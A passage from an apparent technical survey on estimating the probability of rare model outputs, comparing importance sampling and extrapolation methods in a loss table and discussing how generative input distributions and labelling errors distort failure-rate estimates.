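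The loss was p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions. The best constant guess represents random sampling.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
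| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall, although their ranking varied between input distributions. Even the best result on the largest model was no better than underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8. Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling must fail. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

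The ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which a user would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the method of recombined parts tended to overestimate.

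Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages, so that a probability of 10⁻⁸ could be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but recombination did best when underestimates were penalized much more. The staged method depends on a fitted distribution of the model's activations, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

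Other recent work estimates how often a model gives a rare response to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to match brute-force estimates of how often a model responds harmfully, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies related methods to complete texts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws only from the original model but copies the unfinished responses that look most likely to lead to the rare event. The paper proves that its estimate is right on average however the responses to copy are chosen. These methods measure the risk from one input and don't help to find the inputs on which a model fails.

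### False failures and missing answers

Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution when no exact one is available. An estimated failure rate then applies to the inputs this model generates, which may differ from real ones. A search for failures can be even less reliable because it steers toward inputs where the generative model and the real distribution differ.

Every design in the engineer's pool of 10,000 is real, so a density model that overrates some strange designs does little harm if the pool contains none of them. But a search can construct those designs. The task model probably does badly on them, and the density model wrongly puts them above the floor, so the search is likely to return them as in-distribution failures. The house numbers in the likelihood paradox are an example of how large such mistakes can be.

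Each new input also needs a correct answer, except in Wu and Hilton's work, which only looks at which token the model predicts. For the spheres, the radius gives the answer. Angell and colleagues use another model to judge whether a response is harmful, so that model's mistakes affect their estimates. For images, the intended label is correct only if the generator kept the category. If a tenth of the NICO++ images had lost their category and ResNet-50 was marked wrong on all of them, a quarter of its apparent failures would be false, and its error rate on the valid images would be 34% instead of 40%.

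The engineer gets the answer from the solver, which takes an hour per run, so a search with 1,000 steps would take about six weeks. She could replace the true error with a number she can compute without the solver, for example by searching for inputs with a high likelihood whose predictions have a low conditional likelihood. But both likelihoods would come from the same density model, so the search might find that model's mistakes instead of the task model's. She would still have to run the solver on the inputs it found and ask someone who knows the designs whether a real one could look like that.
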